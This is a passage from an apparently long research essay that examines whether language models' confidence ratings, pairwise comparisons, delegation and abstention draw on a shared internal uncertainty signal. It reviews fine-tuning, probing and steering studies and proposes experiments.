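Steyvers and colleagues infer from the missing transfer that ratings and comparisons do not express a single uncertainty signal. Written out in full, the argument for this starts from three premises:

1. Both tasks read the same latent confidence $u$.
2. Training on either task improves $u$, so that it separates right answers from wrong ones better than before.
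3. When $u$ improves, performance on both tasks improves by enough to measure.

Suppose that ratings and comparisons both depend on a shared latent confidence $u$, that training on either task improves $u$, and that this improvement shows up in the other task. Then a model trained on comparisons should give better ratings, and a model trained on ratings should make better comparisons. For the most part, neither happened, so at least one of the three premises is false, though the result doesn't show which. Steyvers and colleagues reject the shared latent confidence, but one could also keep it and conclude that training left $u$ unchanged, or that $u$ improved without a visible effect on the untrained task.

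Their discussion section similarly leaves open whether joint training makes a model's uncertainty representations more widely shared or only improves how the model reads them out. The same question applies to training on one task.

### One shared signal and no transfer

Answers A to F from the first section show how this might happen. A, B and D are correct. Suppose the latent values, from A to F, are 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the model writes 0.95 for values of 4 or more, 0.85 for 2 and 3, and 0.65 for 1. These are the ratings from the earlier table, and their AUC is 0.72.

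The same values determine the comparisons:

$$P(q_1)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\kappa\,(u(q_1)-u(q_2))}}$$

$\kappa$ sets how reliably the model picks the question with the higher value. If $\kappa$ is 0.5, the model picks the correct answer in 73% of comparisons, averaged over the nine pairs with one correct and one incorrect answer. Training can then change one part of the model at a time.

| What training changes | Rating AUC | Comparison score |
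|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Rating readout: a different number for each latent value | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| Comparison readout: $\kappa$ rises from 0.5 to 2 | 0.72 | 0.87 |
| Latent confidence: C and D swap values | 1.00 | 0.80 |

A finer rating scale raises the AUC to 0.89. These latent values don't allow a higher AUC, because D is right but ranks below C, which is wrong. The comparisons don't use the rating scale, so they stay the same. Reducing the noise in the comparisons improves them but doesn't change the ratings. In both cases training helps only the trained task, which is the pattern Steyvers and colleagues found, even though both tasks use the same $u$. Training improves $u$ itself only in the last row, where both scores rise although neither readout has changed.

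In the model, a real improvement in $u$ could also go unnoticed. If $\kappa$ is 0.1, the original comparisons are right 56% of the time, and swapping C and D raises this only to 57%. Llama's comparisons started out about as weak, with AUCc between 0.53 and 0.61, so its latent confidence could have improved without a visible change in them. An improvement should have been easier to detect for GPT-4.1-mini on MetaMedQA and TriviaQA, where its AUCc started at 0.67 and 0.68. Rating training raised neither by more than 0.01, which is better evidence that $u$ did not improve or that the comparisons don't use it.

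There is some reason to expect training to act on the readout. Fine-tuning raises the probability of the exact tokens in each target reply. GPT-4.1-mini was at first so overconfident on GSM8K that writing lower numbers would almost always have brought its replies closer to the targets. It could learn to write lower numbers without getting better at evaluating its answers.

### What a higher AUC requires

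However, learning to write lower numbers can't be the whole explanation, because a strictly increasing rescaling leaves AUC unchanged. Steyvers and colleagues illustrate this with an ablation in which they trained some versions of GPT-4.1-mini on the raw consistency scores instead of the accuracies $a(s)$. Within a dataset, the two kinds of label put questions in nearly the same order. The resulting models' AUCs differed by only 0.01, which could be due to chance, but the accuracy-based labels lowered ECE by 0.27.

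The rise in AUC after rating training therefore needs another source, and the candidates make different predictions about transfer.

| Source of the gain | Example | Expected effect on comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Broken ties | Two answers once rated 0.95 now get 0.6 and 0.8 | None |
| A less noisy readout | Repeated ratings of one answer vary less | None, if the noise arises while writing the rating |
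| Different input features | Ratings start to reflect how rare a topic is | Some, if the comparison can use the same features |
| A changed latent confidence | The network evaluates answers better | An improvement, if the comparison reads that value reliably |

A rough calculation shows how much broken ties could explain. Let $t$ be the share of correct–incorrect pairs whose ratings were tied before training, and $f$ the share of those ties that the new ratings put in the right order. If the order of all other pairs stays the same, then

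$$\Delta\mathrm{AUC}=t\left(f-\tfrac12\right).$$

On MMLU-PRO, the AUC rose by 0.16. The consistency scores behind the training labels order 71% of such pairs correctly on this test set. If the trained ratings resolve old ties equally well, $t$ would have to be 0.16/0.21, or 76%, to produce that rise. The same calculation gives 77% for GSM8K but only 28% for TriviaQA.

For 76% of pairs to be tied, a single number would have to make up more than 85% of the original ratings. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro's ratings were less clustered than that, with Dai and Wang finding that it gave 68% of its answers the same rating. GPT-4.1-mini's ratings clustered around several values, such as 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95. Unless one number dominates, broken ties could explain the gain on TriviaQA but not all of the gain on the other two datasets. Steyvers and colleagues have made the models' responses public, so anyone can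 count the ties.

Beyond some point, using more distinct confidence values doesn't help. GPT-4.1-mini used 12 different values after training on TriviaQA without noise added to the labels, and 81 after training with noise. Across all the within-domain tests, the AUC was 0.77 without noise and 0.76 with it, so a dozen values were apparently enough to express what the model had learned about its answers.

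Ties can't explain the gains from comparison training, since the model must always choose Q1 or Q2. AUCc on MMLU-PRO rose from 0.57 to 0.72, so the model must have become less noisy, used different features or computed a better latent confidence. Less noise is plausible because comparing involves steps that rating doesn't, such as keeping track of which estimate belongs to which question. A model could learn those steps without improving its ratings.

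### Whether training changes the features or the readout

In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudever (2026) trained ten small open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, how much probability they would give to the correct option. A linear probe at the end of the network made the prediction. They trained it together with LoRA adapters, small sets of added weights that change the network's own computations. On held-out topics, the predictions correlated with accuracy at 0.73 on average, while the untrained models' stated numbers correlated with it at 0.04. Part of that gap may come from using a probe instead of written numbers.

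The researchers then asked whether the trained predictions followed accuracy or output consistency. They define output consistency from the probabilities $p_i$ that the model gives to the $M$ answer options:

$$\mathrm{Con}=1+\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{M}p_i\log p_i}{\log M}$$

Consistency is 1 when the model puts all its probability on one option and 0 when it spreads the probability evenly. On a question where the model puts nearly all its probability on a wrong option, consistency is high and accuracy is close to zero, so such questions distinguish between the two explanations.

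On medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B's predictions correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). It gave high predictions for many questions on which it reliably chose a wrong answer. On arithmetic, its predictions correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). The arithmetic test questions closely resembled the training questions, while the medical ones came from separate specialties. Models trained on arithmetic also switched to following consistency on medical or general science questions. Across 38,581 test questions, predictions followed consistency more closely the further a question was from the training data.

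Consistency tracking appeared early in training and carried over to new subjects, as one would expect if the models already encoded how concentrated their answers were and training mainly taught the probe to read it. Accuracy tracking developed later and held up only on questions similar to the training data, as if the models had learned which kinds of questions they tend to get wrong. When the researchers moved the probe to the middle of the network, consistency tracking remained but accuracy tracking largely disappeared.

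These results suggest that confidence training improves the readout of an existing signal and also adds new, more local features. They can't show how much each contributes, because Yax and colleagues trained the adapters and the probe together. Training only the probe, with the rest of the network frozen, would isolate the improvement in readout.

If the same happens in GPT-4.1-mini, its gains on new subjects would come mostly from better access to a consistency signal, which it would have to learn to access separately for ratings and comparisons. The model could also use what it had learned about particular kinds of questions for both tasks, but only on familiar datasets, where its clearest transfer occurred. This explanation fits the evidence only loosely, because Steyvers and colleagues base their labels on consistency instead of accuracy on individual questions, and Llama showed little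 transfer even on familiar datasets.

### Choosing before answering

The two tasks also differ in ways that could block transfer even if training improved a shared latent confidence. The most important difference is timing. The model rates an answer after writing it but compares two questions before answering either. If training on ratings teaches a model to better use a confidence value stored after its answer, like the one Kumaran and colleagues found in Gemma, its comparisons won't improve.

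Timing is less of an obstacle to transfer from comparison training to ratings. Whatever the model can work out before answering is still available when it writes a rating, so comparison training could improve ratings. On the held-out datasets, it did not improve GPT-4.1-mini's ratings. Timing can explain this only if the model, when rating an answer, relies on the value stored after the answer and ignores its earlier estimate.

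A model generally has enough information to judge its confidence before it answers. The models that Yax and colleagues trained all made their predictions before answering, and GPT-4.1-mini learned to compare unanswered questions quite well. Seeing the answers may still help, since GPT-4o seemed to do worse when Shrivastava and colleagues removed them from its prompt. A model may also make a different kind of estimate in each case, based on whether it knows the subject before it answers and on whether an answer such as "Kent" looks right afterwards.

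The published prompts show that the model rates and compares at different times relative to answering. They can't show how much this matters, because every version of the model used the same order. Researchers could find out by training four versions, each either to rate or to compare, and to do so either before or after answering, and then testing each version on all four tasks. If skills transferred between ratings and comparisons only when the timing matched, the difference in timing, not the form of the judgement, would be preventing transfer.

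The labels differ too. Steyvers and colleagues calculate $a(s)$ separately for each dataset, so the target rating depends partly on which dataset a question comes from. Ten matching answers on TriviaQA are more likely to be right than ten matching answers on GSM8K, so their target confidence is higher. A model can get closer to its rating targets by recognising the dataset, but this doesn't help in the comparison task because both questions come from the same dataset. Versions trained on one dataset would avoid the problem, but the tests of transfer between tasks didn't include them.

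Training on one output format may also make a model worse at using another. GPT-4.1-mini went through ten epochs of replies that ended in a confidence score. If this disrupted its handling of comparison prompts, the disruption could hide a real gain. Suppose that rating training improved the latent confidence enough to raise AUCc from 0.60 to 0.64, but also made the model choose Q1 on 30% of pairs regardless of the questions. Since the right choice is Q1 half the time, the measured AUCc would be

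$$0.7\times0.64+0.3\times0.5\approx0.60,$$

and the gain would disappear.

This possibility is easy to check. Steyvers and colleagues report figures for position bias in the original model and the comparison-trained versions, but not in the rating-trained version. The public responses should show how often that version chose Q1. If it chose Q1 about half the time on every dataset, a simple preference for one position could not have hidden the gain.

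The paper doesn't give the size of the joint training set, but the researchers have also published their training data, which should show whether the joint versions were trained on more examples than the single-task ones.

A variation on joint training could test whether the rating readout prevents transfer. Researchers could briefly train the original model and the comparison-trained one to rate their confidence, using the same 100 examples, and then compare their ratings. If comparison training had improved a latent confidence that the old rating readout could not use, the comparison-trained model should learn to rate faster. A third model, first trained to choose between pairs on an unrelated basis, such as which question mentions an older event, would show whether any extra training has the same effect.

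### Transfer without a shared latent confidence

Clear transfer would not have proved that the two tasks share a latent confidence. Suppose a model computes its ratings and choices separately, but both computations depend on how familiar it is with the topic. Training on ratings might make the network encode familiarity more precisely. Its choices would then improve too, even though no single confidence value feeds both tasks.

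The model might also learn a shortcut, such as that long questions with several numbers are usually hard. It could apply this shortcut equally well when rating one question and when comparing two, so both AUC and AUCc would rise. One way to detect such shortcuts is to train the model on consistency scores from another model of similar ability. If those scores produced as much transfer as the model's own, it would probably have learned what makes questions hard in general. Only more transfer from its own scores would suggest something closer to self-knowledge.

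Transfer in calibration would be weaker evidence still, since a general habit of giving lower ratings could produce it.

When people change how they use a rating scale, the change can look like a transferable skill. Carpenter, Sherman and colleagues (2019), in *Domain-General Enhancements of Metacognitive Ability Through Adaptive Training*, gave 29 participants eight sessions of feedback on how well their confidence matched their accuracy in judging brightness, while 32 others received feedback only on the brightness task. The first group's confidence scores also improved on an untrained memory task, and Steyvers and Peters cite the study as evidence that people can improve their metacognition. However, those scores mix calibration with discrimination, and the group had become more confident overall. The evidence on whether metacognitive efficiency transferred to memory was inconclusive.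 Rouy, de Gardelle and colleagues (2022), in *Metacognitive Improvement*, reanalysed the data and found that efficiency rose abruptly at the start of training, when the experimenters introduced rewards and changed the meaning of the confidence scale, with no significant gain after that. When they kept both constant in a new experiment with 18 participants, they found moderate evidence that training had no effect on efficiency. In experiments with 518 adults, Haddara and Rahnev (2022) found that feedback affected how people responded but did not improve their metacognitive sensitivity, even after seven days. These experiments all tested training within one form of judgement or its transfer to a new subject, so they can't show whether practice with ratings helps people compare their confidence in different answers.

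### Checking a model's ratings against its choices

A more direct behavioural test needs no training. Researchers could ask a model to rate its confidence on each of several hundred questions, then ask it to compare pairs of the same questions and see whether it chooses the one it rated higher. The model should answer the questions either before both kinds of judgement or after both. Researchers should present each pair in both orders and repeat each judgement many times.

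The repetitions are necessary because even a single shared signal would not produce perfect agreement. Suppose that each choice reflects the true order of the latent values 90% of the time and each pair of ratings does so 80% of the time, with independent errors. Choices and ratings will agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$0.9\times0.8+0.1\times0.2=0.74$$

The two tasks agree 74% of the time here even though they fully share $u$, so this level of agreement does not by itself show that the signals are partly separate. By the same calculation, two repeated choices would agree 82% of the time and two repeated pairs of ratings 68%. Agreement between the tasks falls between these figures, as expected if the tasks differ only in noise.

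Now suppose that each task has its own latent confidence, and that the two disagree about the order of 15% of pairs. The agreement between choices and ratings drops to

$$0.85\times0.74+0.15\times0.26\approx0.67,$$

while the agreement within each task stays the same. With 1,000 independent pairs, the standard error would be about 1.4 percentage points, so a difference of seven points would be easy to detect. Real pairs vary in difficulty, which makes the expected agreement harder to calculate, but repeated judgements of each pair would allow researchers to estimate it.

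High agreement could still come from common evidence. To allow for this, researchers could predict the choices from several differences between the questions at once:

$$\log\frac{P(q_1)}{1-P(q_1)}=\beta_0+\beta_1\Delta c+\beta_2\Delta s+\beta_3\Delta d$$

Here $\Delta c$ is the difference between the model's average ratings of the two questions, $\Delta s$ is the difference in self-consistency, and $\Delta d$ is the difference in general difficulty, measured, for instance, by how many other models get each question wrong. The constant $\beta_0$ captures a preference for the first or second position. If $\beta_1$ stays clearly above zero, the ratings contain information about the choices that neither self-consistency nor general difficulty provides.

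Pairs are most revealing when a model's ratings are wrong in an unusual way. Suppose it gives "Kent", its answer to the question about Henry I, an average rating of 0.95 although only four out of ten samples agree, and gives its answer about tungsten 0.80 although all ten agree. Suppose also that other models find the tungsten question easier. Self-consistency and general difficulty would then both favour the tungsten question. If the model still keeps choosing the question about Henry I, its ratings and choices share an error that neither factor explains. Many such cases would be good evidence for a common signal, though two separate computations could still make the same mistake if both used the same misleading information.

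Some of the data for this test already exist. Steyvers and colleagues don't report whether a model's ratings predict its choices, but they drew the test pairs from the same sets of questions they used to test ratings. Matching the public responses by question should give a first estimate, though it would have to allow for the difference in timing and the many ties among the original ratings. Shrivastava and colleagues also collected ratings and comparisons for the same answers, with the answers visible during both tasks, but they compared how well each method predicts correctness. *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* reports both measures for whole programming languages, where general difficulty alone could make them agree.

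The same analysis could test whether joint training makes a model's representations of uncertainty more widely shared, as Steyvers and colleagues suggest. If it does, the jointly trained model's ratings should predict its choices better than the original model's ratings predict its own, and the improvement should be larger than a reduction in noise and ties would explain.

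## Other tests of transfer between forms of self-assessment

Besides rating and comparing, a model can act on an estimate of its own reliability by delegating a question to a person or another system, or by abstaining from answering. Both decisions concern a single question, as a rating does, but produce a choice instead of a number, as a comparison does. They can therefore help show whether transfer between rating and comparing fails because rating requires a number or because comparing involves two questions.

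### From delegation to stated confidence

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* studies Llama 3.1 8B on two tasks. In the Delegate Game, the model decides whether to answer a question or defer. In the Explicit Confidence Task, it states its confidence. The paper compares this stated confidence with the model's uncertainty over the answer options, taken from a separate run where the model only answers the question.

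Entropy, $-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i$, is a common measure of such uncertainty, and Yax and colleagues rescaled and reversed it to get their consistency score. If a model gives the four options on one question probabilities of 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05, the entropy is 0.59. If it gives the options on a second question probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the entropy is 1.28. The model's stated confidence should therefore be lower on the second question if it follows the model's uncertainty.

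The researchers used LoRA adapters to train the model on the Delegate Game, with only two labels, "answer" and "delegate". Afterwards, the model's stated confidence matched its answer uncertainty better, even though the labels contained no confidence numbers. The abstract does not give the size of this gain, and it describes transfer only from delegation to ratings.

The comparison labels that Steyvers and colleagues used also had two possible values and no numbers, yet on new subjects they did not improve ratings. If a binary label is enough for delegation training to improve ratings, the lack of numbers probably isn't what prevents comparison training from doing so. A delegation label does carry something that a comparison label lacks, because it places a question on one side of a fixed threshold. If delegation depends on latent confidence, the chance that the model answers is

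$$P(\text{answer})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(u(q)-\tau)}},$$

where $\tau$ is the threshold. With the earlier latent values of 0.4 for the question about Henry I and 2.9 for the one about Australia, and a threshold of 1.5, the model would answer the first 25% of the time and the second 80%. Replacing $\tau$ with the latent value of another question turns this into the formula for a pairwise comparison. In that sense, delegation compares one question with a fixed standard.

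The ratings aren't necessarily more accurate just because they match uncertainty better. Delegation training may have improved the model's access to a consistency signal without helping it detect its confident mistakes, as in the models that Yax and colleagues trained.

Before instruction tuning, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, the model's stated confidence already tracked its answer uncertainty better than chance. Instruction tuning and the LoRA training both strengthened the match. This supports the paper's hypothesis that later training draws on an existing self-evaluation signal. But familiar topics could produce both concentrated answers and high ratings, even in a model that never evaluates itself. As with ratings and comparisons, training one copy on another model's labels would help separate the two explanations.

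The internal analysis supports the behavioural results. After training, the activations from which the model produces its confidence report contained more information about its answer uncertainty. The directions associated with reported confidence also aligned with those associated with answer certainty. Miao and Ungar found almost no overlap between the directions for stated confidence and accuracy in Qwen 2.5 7B, but the two results are compatible because a model can be certain of a wrong answer.

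The researchers also intervened on the relevant directions, which changed the model's confidence reports but left its accuracy largely intact, so the effect was not simply due to a reduced ability to answer. Showing that reports and delegation causally share a signal would require one intervention that changes both. *Reusable Uncertainty Representations Support Metacognitive Behavior in Llama-3.3-70B* provides evidence about delegation without any fine-tuning. Directions associated with uncertainty about answers also transferred to stated confidence and delegation, and steering along them changed how often the model delegated. Removing them had a weaker and more selective effect, which suggests that delegation can also draw on other information.

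### Comparing two solutions to one problem

Transfer can also be tested by training a model on comparisons and then testing it on single questions. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained models to compare two step-by-step solutions (reasoning traces) to the same mathematics problem. The prompt includes the correct answer. The model writes a short analysis and then chooses one of four labels: A is better, B is better, both are equally good, or both are equally bad.

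A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, supplied the labels by judging each pair eight times on correctness, logic, clarity and efficiency. The researchers kept only pairs on which at least five judgements agreed, and built 70,352 training examples from them. Qwen3-235B also stated its confidence in each judgement, which helped the researchers select examples, but the training targets contain only the analysis and the label.

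This is a different task from the one Steyvers and colleagues used, although both involve pairs.

| | Steyvers and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the model compares | Two different questions | Two solutions to one problem |
| What the prompt shows | Only the questions | Both solutions and the correct answer |
| Source of the label | The model's own self-consistency | A larger model's judgement of quality |
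| Possible labels | Q1 or Q2 | A, B, equally good or equally bad |
| Test on single questions | Stated confidence | Abstention |

A model that sees the correct answer can often pick the better solution by checking which one reaches it, without estimating whether it could have solved the problem itself. The training therefore teaches the model to detect errors in solutions, many of which come from other models. The question is whether that skill carries over to the model's own reasoning.

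The main results cover only mathematics and abstention, so they don't show whether pairwise training improves stated confidence. AbstentionBench, the abstention test, contains many questions that a model should not answer as asked because they lack information or rest on a false premise, such as "Do leopards with wings fly faster than birds?" Recognising that false premise is different from knowing that one has forgotten where Henry I was born.

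Li and colleagues score abstention with F1, which combines precision, the share of abstentions that were appropriate, with recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model abstained:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

After the pairwise stage, most of the models went through ordinary training on mathematics solutions and then reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. In the main result, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model gained 5.6 points in F1 over the standard procedure, which has no pairwise stage, but it also trained on about 70,000 more examples. A fairer control replaces those examples with the same number of correct mathematics solutions. The scores below come from a prompt that does not mention abstention.

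| Model | Standard training | Extra solutions | Pairwise training | Pairwise minus extra solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B (no reinforcement learning) | 64.9 | 62.2 | 66.0 | +3.8 |
| Qwen3 14B | 60.8 | 64.4 | 66.4 | +2.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 61.7 | 66.3 | 66.8 | +0.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 58.6 | 67.0 | 64.5 | −2.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 45.4 | 57.4 | 56.5 | −0.9 |

The four smaller models show most or all of the gain over standard training even when the extra examples contain no comparisons. The paper's text gives the Qwen3 4B deficit as 0.5 points, but its table gives 2.5. When the prompt explicitly allowed abstention, pairwise training did better than training on the extra solutions in three models and worse in two, with differences from +3.1 to −2.7.

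F1 can also rise because a model abstains more readily, even if it gets no better at telling which questions call for abstention. Qwen3 14B's abstention rate was 22.7% after standard training and 26.1% after pairwise training, and about nine in ten of the additional abstentions were appropriate. A lower threshold for abstaining could have produced this result from the same underlying signal. The comparison with extra solutions is more favourable, since precision and recall both rose slightly in the 14B and 8B models. But an automated detector classified responses as abstentions, and in an audit of 100 responses it disagreed with the majority of three human annotators on 16. The detector's errors could account for small differences if they affect some versions more than others.

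Pairwise training seemed to protect abstention during reinforcement learning. In Llama 3.2 3B, F1 fell by 14.9 points at that stage after ordinary training and by 4.9 after pairwise training. In the Qwen3 models, F1 changed by −2.6 to −1.2 points after ordinary training and by −0.5 to +0.6 after pairwise training. However, the pairwise-trained models may simply reason better and therefore recognize more often that a problem has no answer. The teacher chose the pairwise-trained 14B model's solutions over the ordinarily trained one's 55.9% of the time, after correction for position bias. This advantage came from problems that both versions got wrong.

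Li and colleagues explain the transfer with a mathematical model in which each solution has a hidden quality score $d$. The language model prefers solution A to solution B when $d_A$ exceeds $d_B$ by at least a margin $\gamma$. If the scores are closer than that, it rates both good when both reach a threshold $t$, and both bad when neither does. The same threshold determines whether it abstains when solving a problem itself. This applies the shared-signal hypothesis to solutions, but Li and colleagues assume the shared score instead of testing for it.

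The labels "equally good" and "equally bad" tie scores to a threshold, which ordinary comparisons can't do. Adding the same constant to every score leaves all the differences unchanged, so a choice between A and B doesn't show whether either is good enough. The two labels made up about 10% of the labels in a sample of 10,000 retained pairs. They may help a model decide when to abstain, but the researchers didn't compare training with and without them. The threshold information also can't explain why comparison training on questions failed to improve the AUC of ratings, since adding a constant to every score doesn't change AUC.

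### Training within one format

Several methods improve self-assessment by training the form they then measure. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026), models learn to judge their own direct answers. The measure is $d'_{\text{type2}}$, conventionally defined as

$$d'_{\text{type2}}=z(H)-z(F),$$

where $H$ is the share of correct answers that the model judges correct, $F$ is the share of incorrect answers that it judges correct, and $z$ converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. A model that calls every answer correct has equal values of $H$ and $F$ and so shows no discrimination, however accurate it is.

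After training, Qwen2.5 3B reached 1.02, while Gemini 3 Flash, which answers far more questions correctly, scored 0.68 without this training. Under the usual assumption of two normal curves with equal spread, these values correspond to AUCs of about 0.76 and 0.68. So even a small model can learn to judge its answers fairly well, but this result doesn't show whether the same model would also choose better between two questions.

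*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* describes a method that first trains a model's numerical confidence scores and then edits its outputs so that their natural wording reflects those scores. Because the second stage deliberately links the two formats, better wording after it is not evidence that the effects of training the scores transferred to wording inside the network.

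### How closely decisions follow ratings

If ratings, delegation and abstention share a signal, they should be related before any special training. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025), which introduced the Delegate Game, found that, after allowing for surface cues to difficulty, delegation decisions were in most cases more strongly related to the entropy of the model's answers than its self-reported confidence was. Delegation may therefore reveal uncertainty that the ratings convey poorly, in which case training a model to delegate could also improve its ratings.

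Models can use somewhat different information for two decisions about the same single question, depending on how the decision is worded. In a variant where models passed on a question instead of delegating it, their choices followed objective difficulty more closely than in the Delegate Game. The link with entropy seemed weaker, but that difference was not quite statistically significant ($p=0.057$).

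*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* reports that, in four models, stated confidence and confidence calculated from token probabilities each helped to predict abstention when the regression included both. The paper takes this as evidence of a distinct self-assessment signal. However, two noisy measures of a single signal would also each improve predictions of a decision based on that signal. For example, if each measure equals the signal plus independent noise of the same variance, one measure explains 50% of the variation in the signal and the two together explain 67%.

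Noise and ties also complicate a negative result. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) reports that abstention decisions followed stated confidence only weakly in ten open models, by 0.062 on the paper's measure, with an interval from 0.029 to 0.095. But stated confidence was nearly always at the top of the scale, so it could predict little about any decision. A comparison with P(True), the probability a model gives to "True" when asked whether its answer is true, largely avoids this problem. On average, the models' decisions rejected more correct answers than a ranking by P(True) would have at the same number of answered questions. The result varied widely among models and changed with how the researchers counted abstentions.

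A model's decision may also depend on words already in its reasoning. *Nudgeability* (2026) tested this by cutting off a model's reasoning and inserting a sentence of confidence, doubt or neither before the model decided whether to delegate. On one task, Qwen3-8B delegated 35.4% of the time with no added sentence, 50.1% after a sentence expressing doubt, 27.7% after one expressing confidence, and 27.4% after a neutral one. Expressions of doubt clearly affected the decision here, but the confident sentence lowered the rate about as much as the neutral one, so its effect may have come from adding any sentence at all.

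In models that reason in writing, transfer could also happen through the text. Training on delegation could teach a model to write "I'm not sure" more selectively, and its ratings might then improve because it reads those words before giving a number. Such a model would use a common signal in a sense, but the signal would be in the text. Blocking or replacing the written expressions of doubt would show how much of the transfer depended on them.

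### One item or two

The training results partly fit the idea that skills transfer between judgements of a single item but fail when one task requires a comparison.

| Training | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rating one answer | Comparing two questions | Almost no transfer |
| Comparing two questions | Rating one answer | None on average on new datasets; a clear gain for GPT-4.1-mini on MMLU-PRO |
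| Delegating one question | Rating confidence on one question | Ratings follow answer uncertainty better |
| Comparing two solutions | Abstaining on one question | Better than extra solutions in three of five models, worse in two |

This is too little evidence to establish the pattern. The only positive result between two single-item tasks comes from one 8-billion-parameter model, and it measures how closely ratings track uncertainty, while the AUC that Steyvers and colleagues used for ratings measures how closely they track correctness. Comparison training might therefore have improved ratings on the first measure even where it did not improve their AUC. The gain on MMLU-PRO is also an exception to the pattern, because training on comparisons between two questions improved ratings of single questions.

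The abstention results are inconclusive. If the gains in the larger models are real, training on pairs can improve decisions about single questions, contrary to the pattern. But both solutions in a pair address the same problem, so the model never has to compare its knowledge of two subjects, and the abstention test mostly concerns defects in questions. In the smaller models, training on pairs has no advantage over training on extra solutions.

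Even if the pattern held, the number of items might not be the cause, because the rating and comparison tasks also differed in timing. The two tasks in the delegation study may have been closer in timing, since a delegation decision normally comes before the answer and the confidence task compares ratings with uncertainty from a separate run. Both of those tasks also require the model to judge a question against an absolute standard, whereas a comparison requires only a relative judgement.

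Training copies of one model on different tasks could separate these possibilities. Researchers would train one copy to rate questions, one to delegate them and one to compare them, using the same questions and consistency scores and asking for the judgement before the answer. A fourth copy would see two questions but decide only whether to delegate the first. All four would then rate single questions. If delegation training improved ratings as much with two questions as with one, while comparison training still did not help, the obstacle would be the relative judgement and not the presence of a second question.

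## Searching inside the network for a common signal

A model can express uncertainty through a number, hedged wording, a yes-or-no judgment of its own answer, or a decision to abstain. If these outputs depend on one internal confidence signal, researchers should be able to find that signal in the activations and change several of the outputs by altering it. Most studies compare two forms of uncertainty within one network and test whether they share an activation direction, a location or a cause.

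### Accuracy and stated confidence

In Qwen 2.5 7B, the probes that Miao and Ungar trained to predict accuracy and stated confidence had almost perpendicular weights, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 at every layer. How strongly this counts against a common signal depends on how they obtained the two weight directions.

They used three kinds of prompt. One asked the model to solve a problem and did not mention confidence, one asked for a rating from 0 to 100 without a solution, and one asked for a rating followed by a solution. They recorded activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The accuracy probe learned to predict how often the model solved each problem in 50 attempts, and at layer 21 its output correlated with this accuracy at 0.80. The other probe learned to predict the ratings the model gave in response to the second prompt. The model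 gave these ratings before producing any answer, so in timing they resemble Steyvers and colleagues' comparison task more than their rating task.

Two single directions can be perpendicular even if the network stores related information along other directions. Miao and Ungar therefore also compared sets of up to ten directions for each quantity.

| Measure of overlap | Result across layers | Value if nothing is shared |
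|---|---|---|
| Average angle between the two sets | 76.0° to 79.6° | About 79.1° (random sets) |
| Highest correlation between readouts from the two sets | 0.40 at layer 6, mostly 0.23 to 0.36 | Near 0 |
| Share of $R^2$ the confidence probe keeps after removal of the accuracy directions | 96% to 99% | 100% |
| Share of $R^2$ the accuracy probe keeps after removal of the confidence directions | 72% to 96% | 100% |

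The overlap is small but not zero. The best-matched readouts correlate at 0.40, so they share 16% of their variance. At some layers, the accuracy probe loses more than a quarter of its explanatory power when the confidence directions are removed.

Miao and Ungar got different angles with a simpler method. They subtracted the average activations for low ratings from those for high ratings, did the same for low and high accuracy, and compared the two differences. The cosine similarity reached +0.26 at layer 21 when the prompt asked only for a rating, but fell to −0.63 at layer 15 when it asked for a rating and a solution. They attribute the reversal to interference from reasoning, but the activations come from the end of the prompt, before the model has written any reasoning, so the cause would have to be the instruction to solve the problem.

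Miao and Ungar also changed the ratings by steering. To build the vector, they gave the model each question under 11 versions of the prompt, most with a note about how cautious to be, such as an instruction to assume that it was probably wrong. For each question, they subtracted the average activations for ratings below 25 from those for ratings above 75, and they averaged these differences over questions. Raising the steering strength from its lowest to its highest value moved the average rating on TriviaQA from 17.8 to 87.7 in Llama 3.1 8B (layer 24), but only from 45.5 to 67.8 in Qwen (layer 21). A vector built from mathematics problems also shifted ratings of trivia questions, so the vector is not specific to one subject.

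Subtracting within each question removes the effect of the question's difficulty, as Miao and Ungar intended, but it also removes any latent confidence that doesn't change with the note. The resulting vector may mostly encode how cautious the model has been told to sound. If so, it could control the rating without being an estimate of anything.

The same design could lower the measured overlap with accuracy. If the data for the confidence probe included the notes, and the notes caused 80% of the variance in ratings, the ratings would have a correlation of only $\sqrt{0.2}\approx0.45$ with accuracy, even if the remaining variance followed accuracy perfectly.

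Even if accuracy and stated confidence followed completely separate directions inside the network, the shared-signal hypothesis would remain open, because the model's pairwise choices could follow either one. If they followed the accuracy direction, ratings and choices would rely on different signals. This could explain why GPT-4.1-mini's comparisons on GSM8K were informative before training when its ratings were not. If they followed the stated-confidence direction, both tasks would rely on the same poor signal.

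### Perpendicular directions with a common source

The angle between two probes depends only on their weights, but the relation between their predictions also depends on how the activations vary together. If $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the weights and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations, the predictions correlate at

$$r=\frac{w_1^{\top}\Sigma\,w_2}{\sqrt{(w_1^{\top}\Sigma\,w_1)(w_2^{\top}\Sigma\,w_2)}}.$$

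Suppose an early layer computes a latent confidence $u$ with variance 1, and later layers copy it into two activations, each with independent noise of variance 0.25. One probe, with weights (1, 0), reads only the first activation, and another, with weights (0, 1), reads only the second. Their cosine similarity is zero, but their predictions correlate at $1/1.25=0.8$ because both activations contain $u$.

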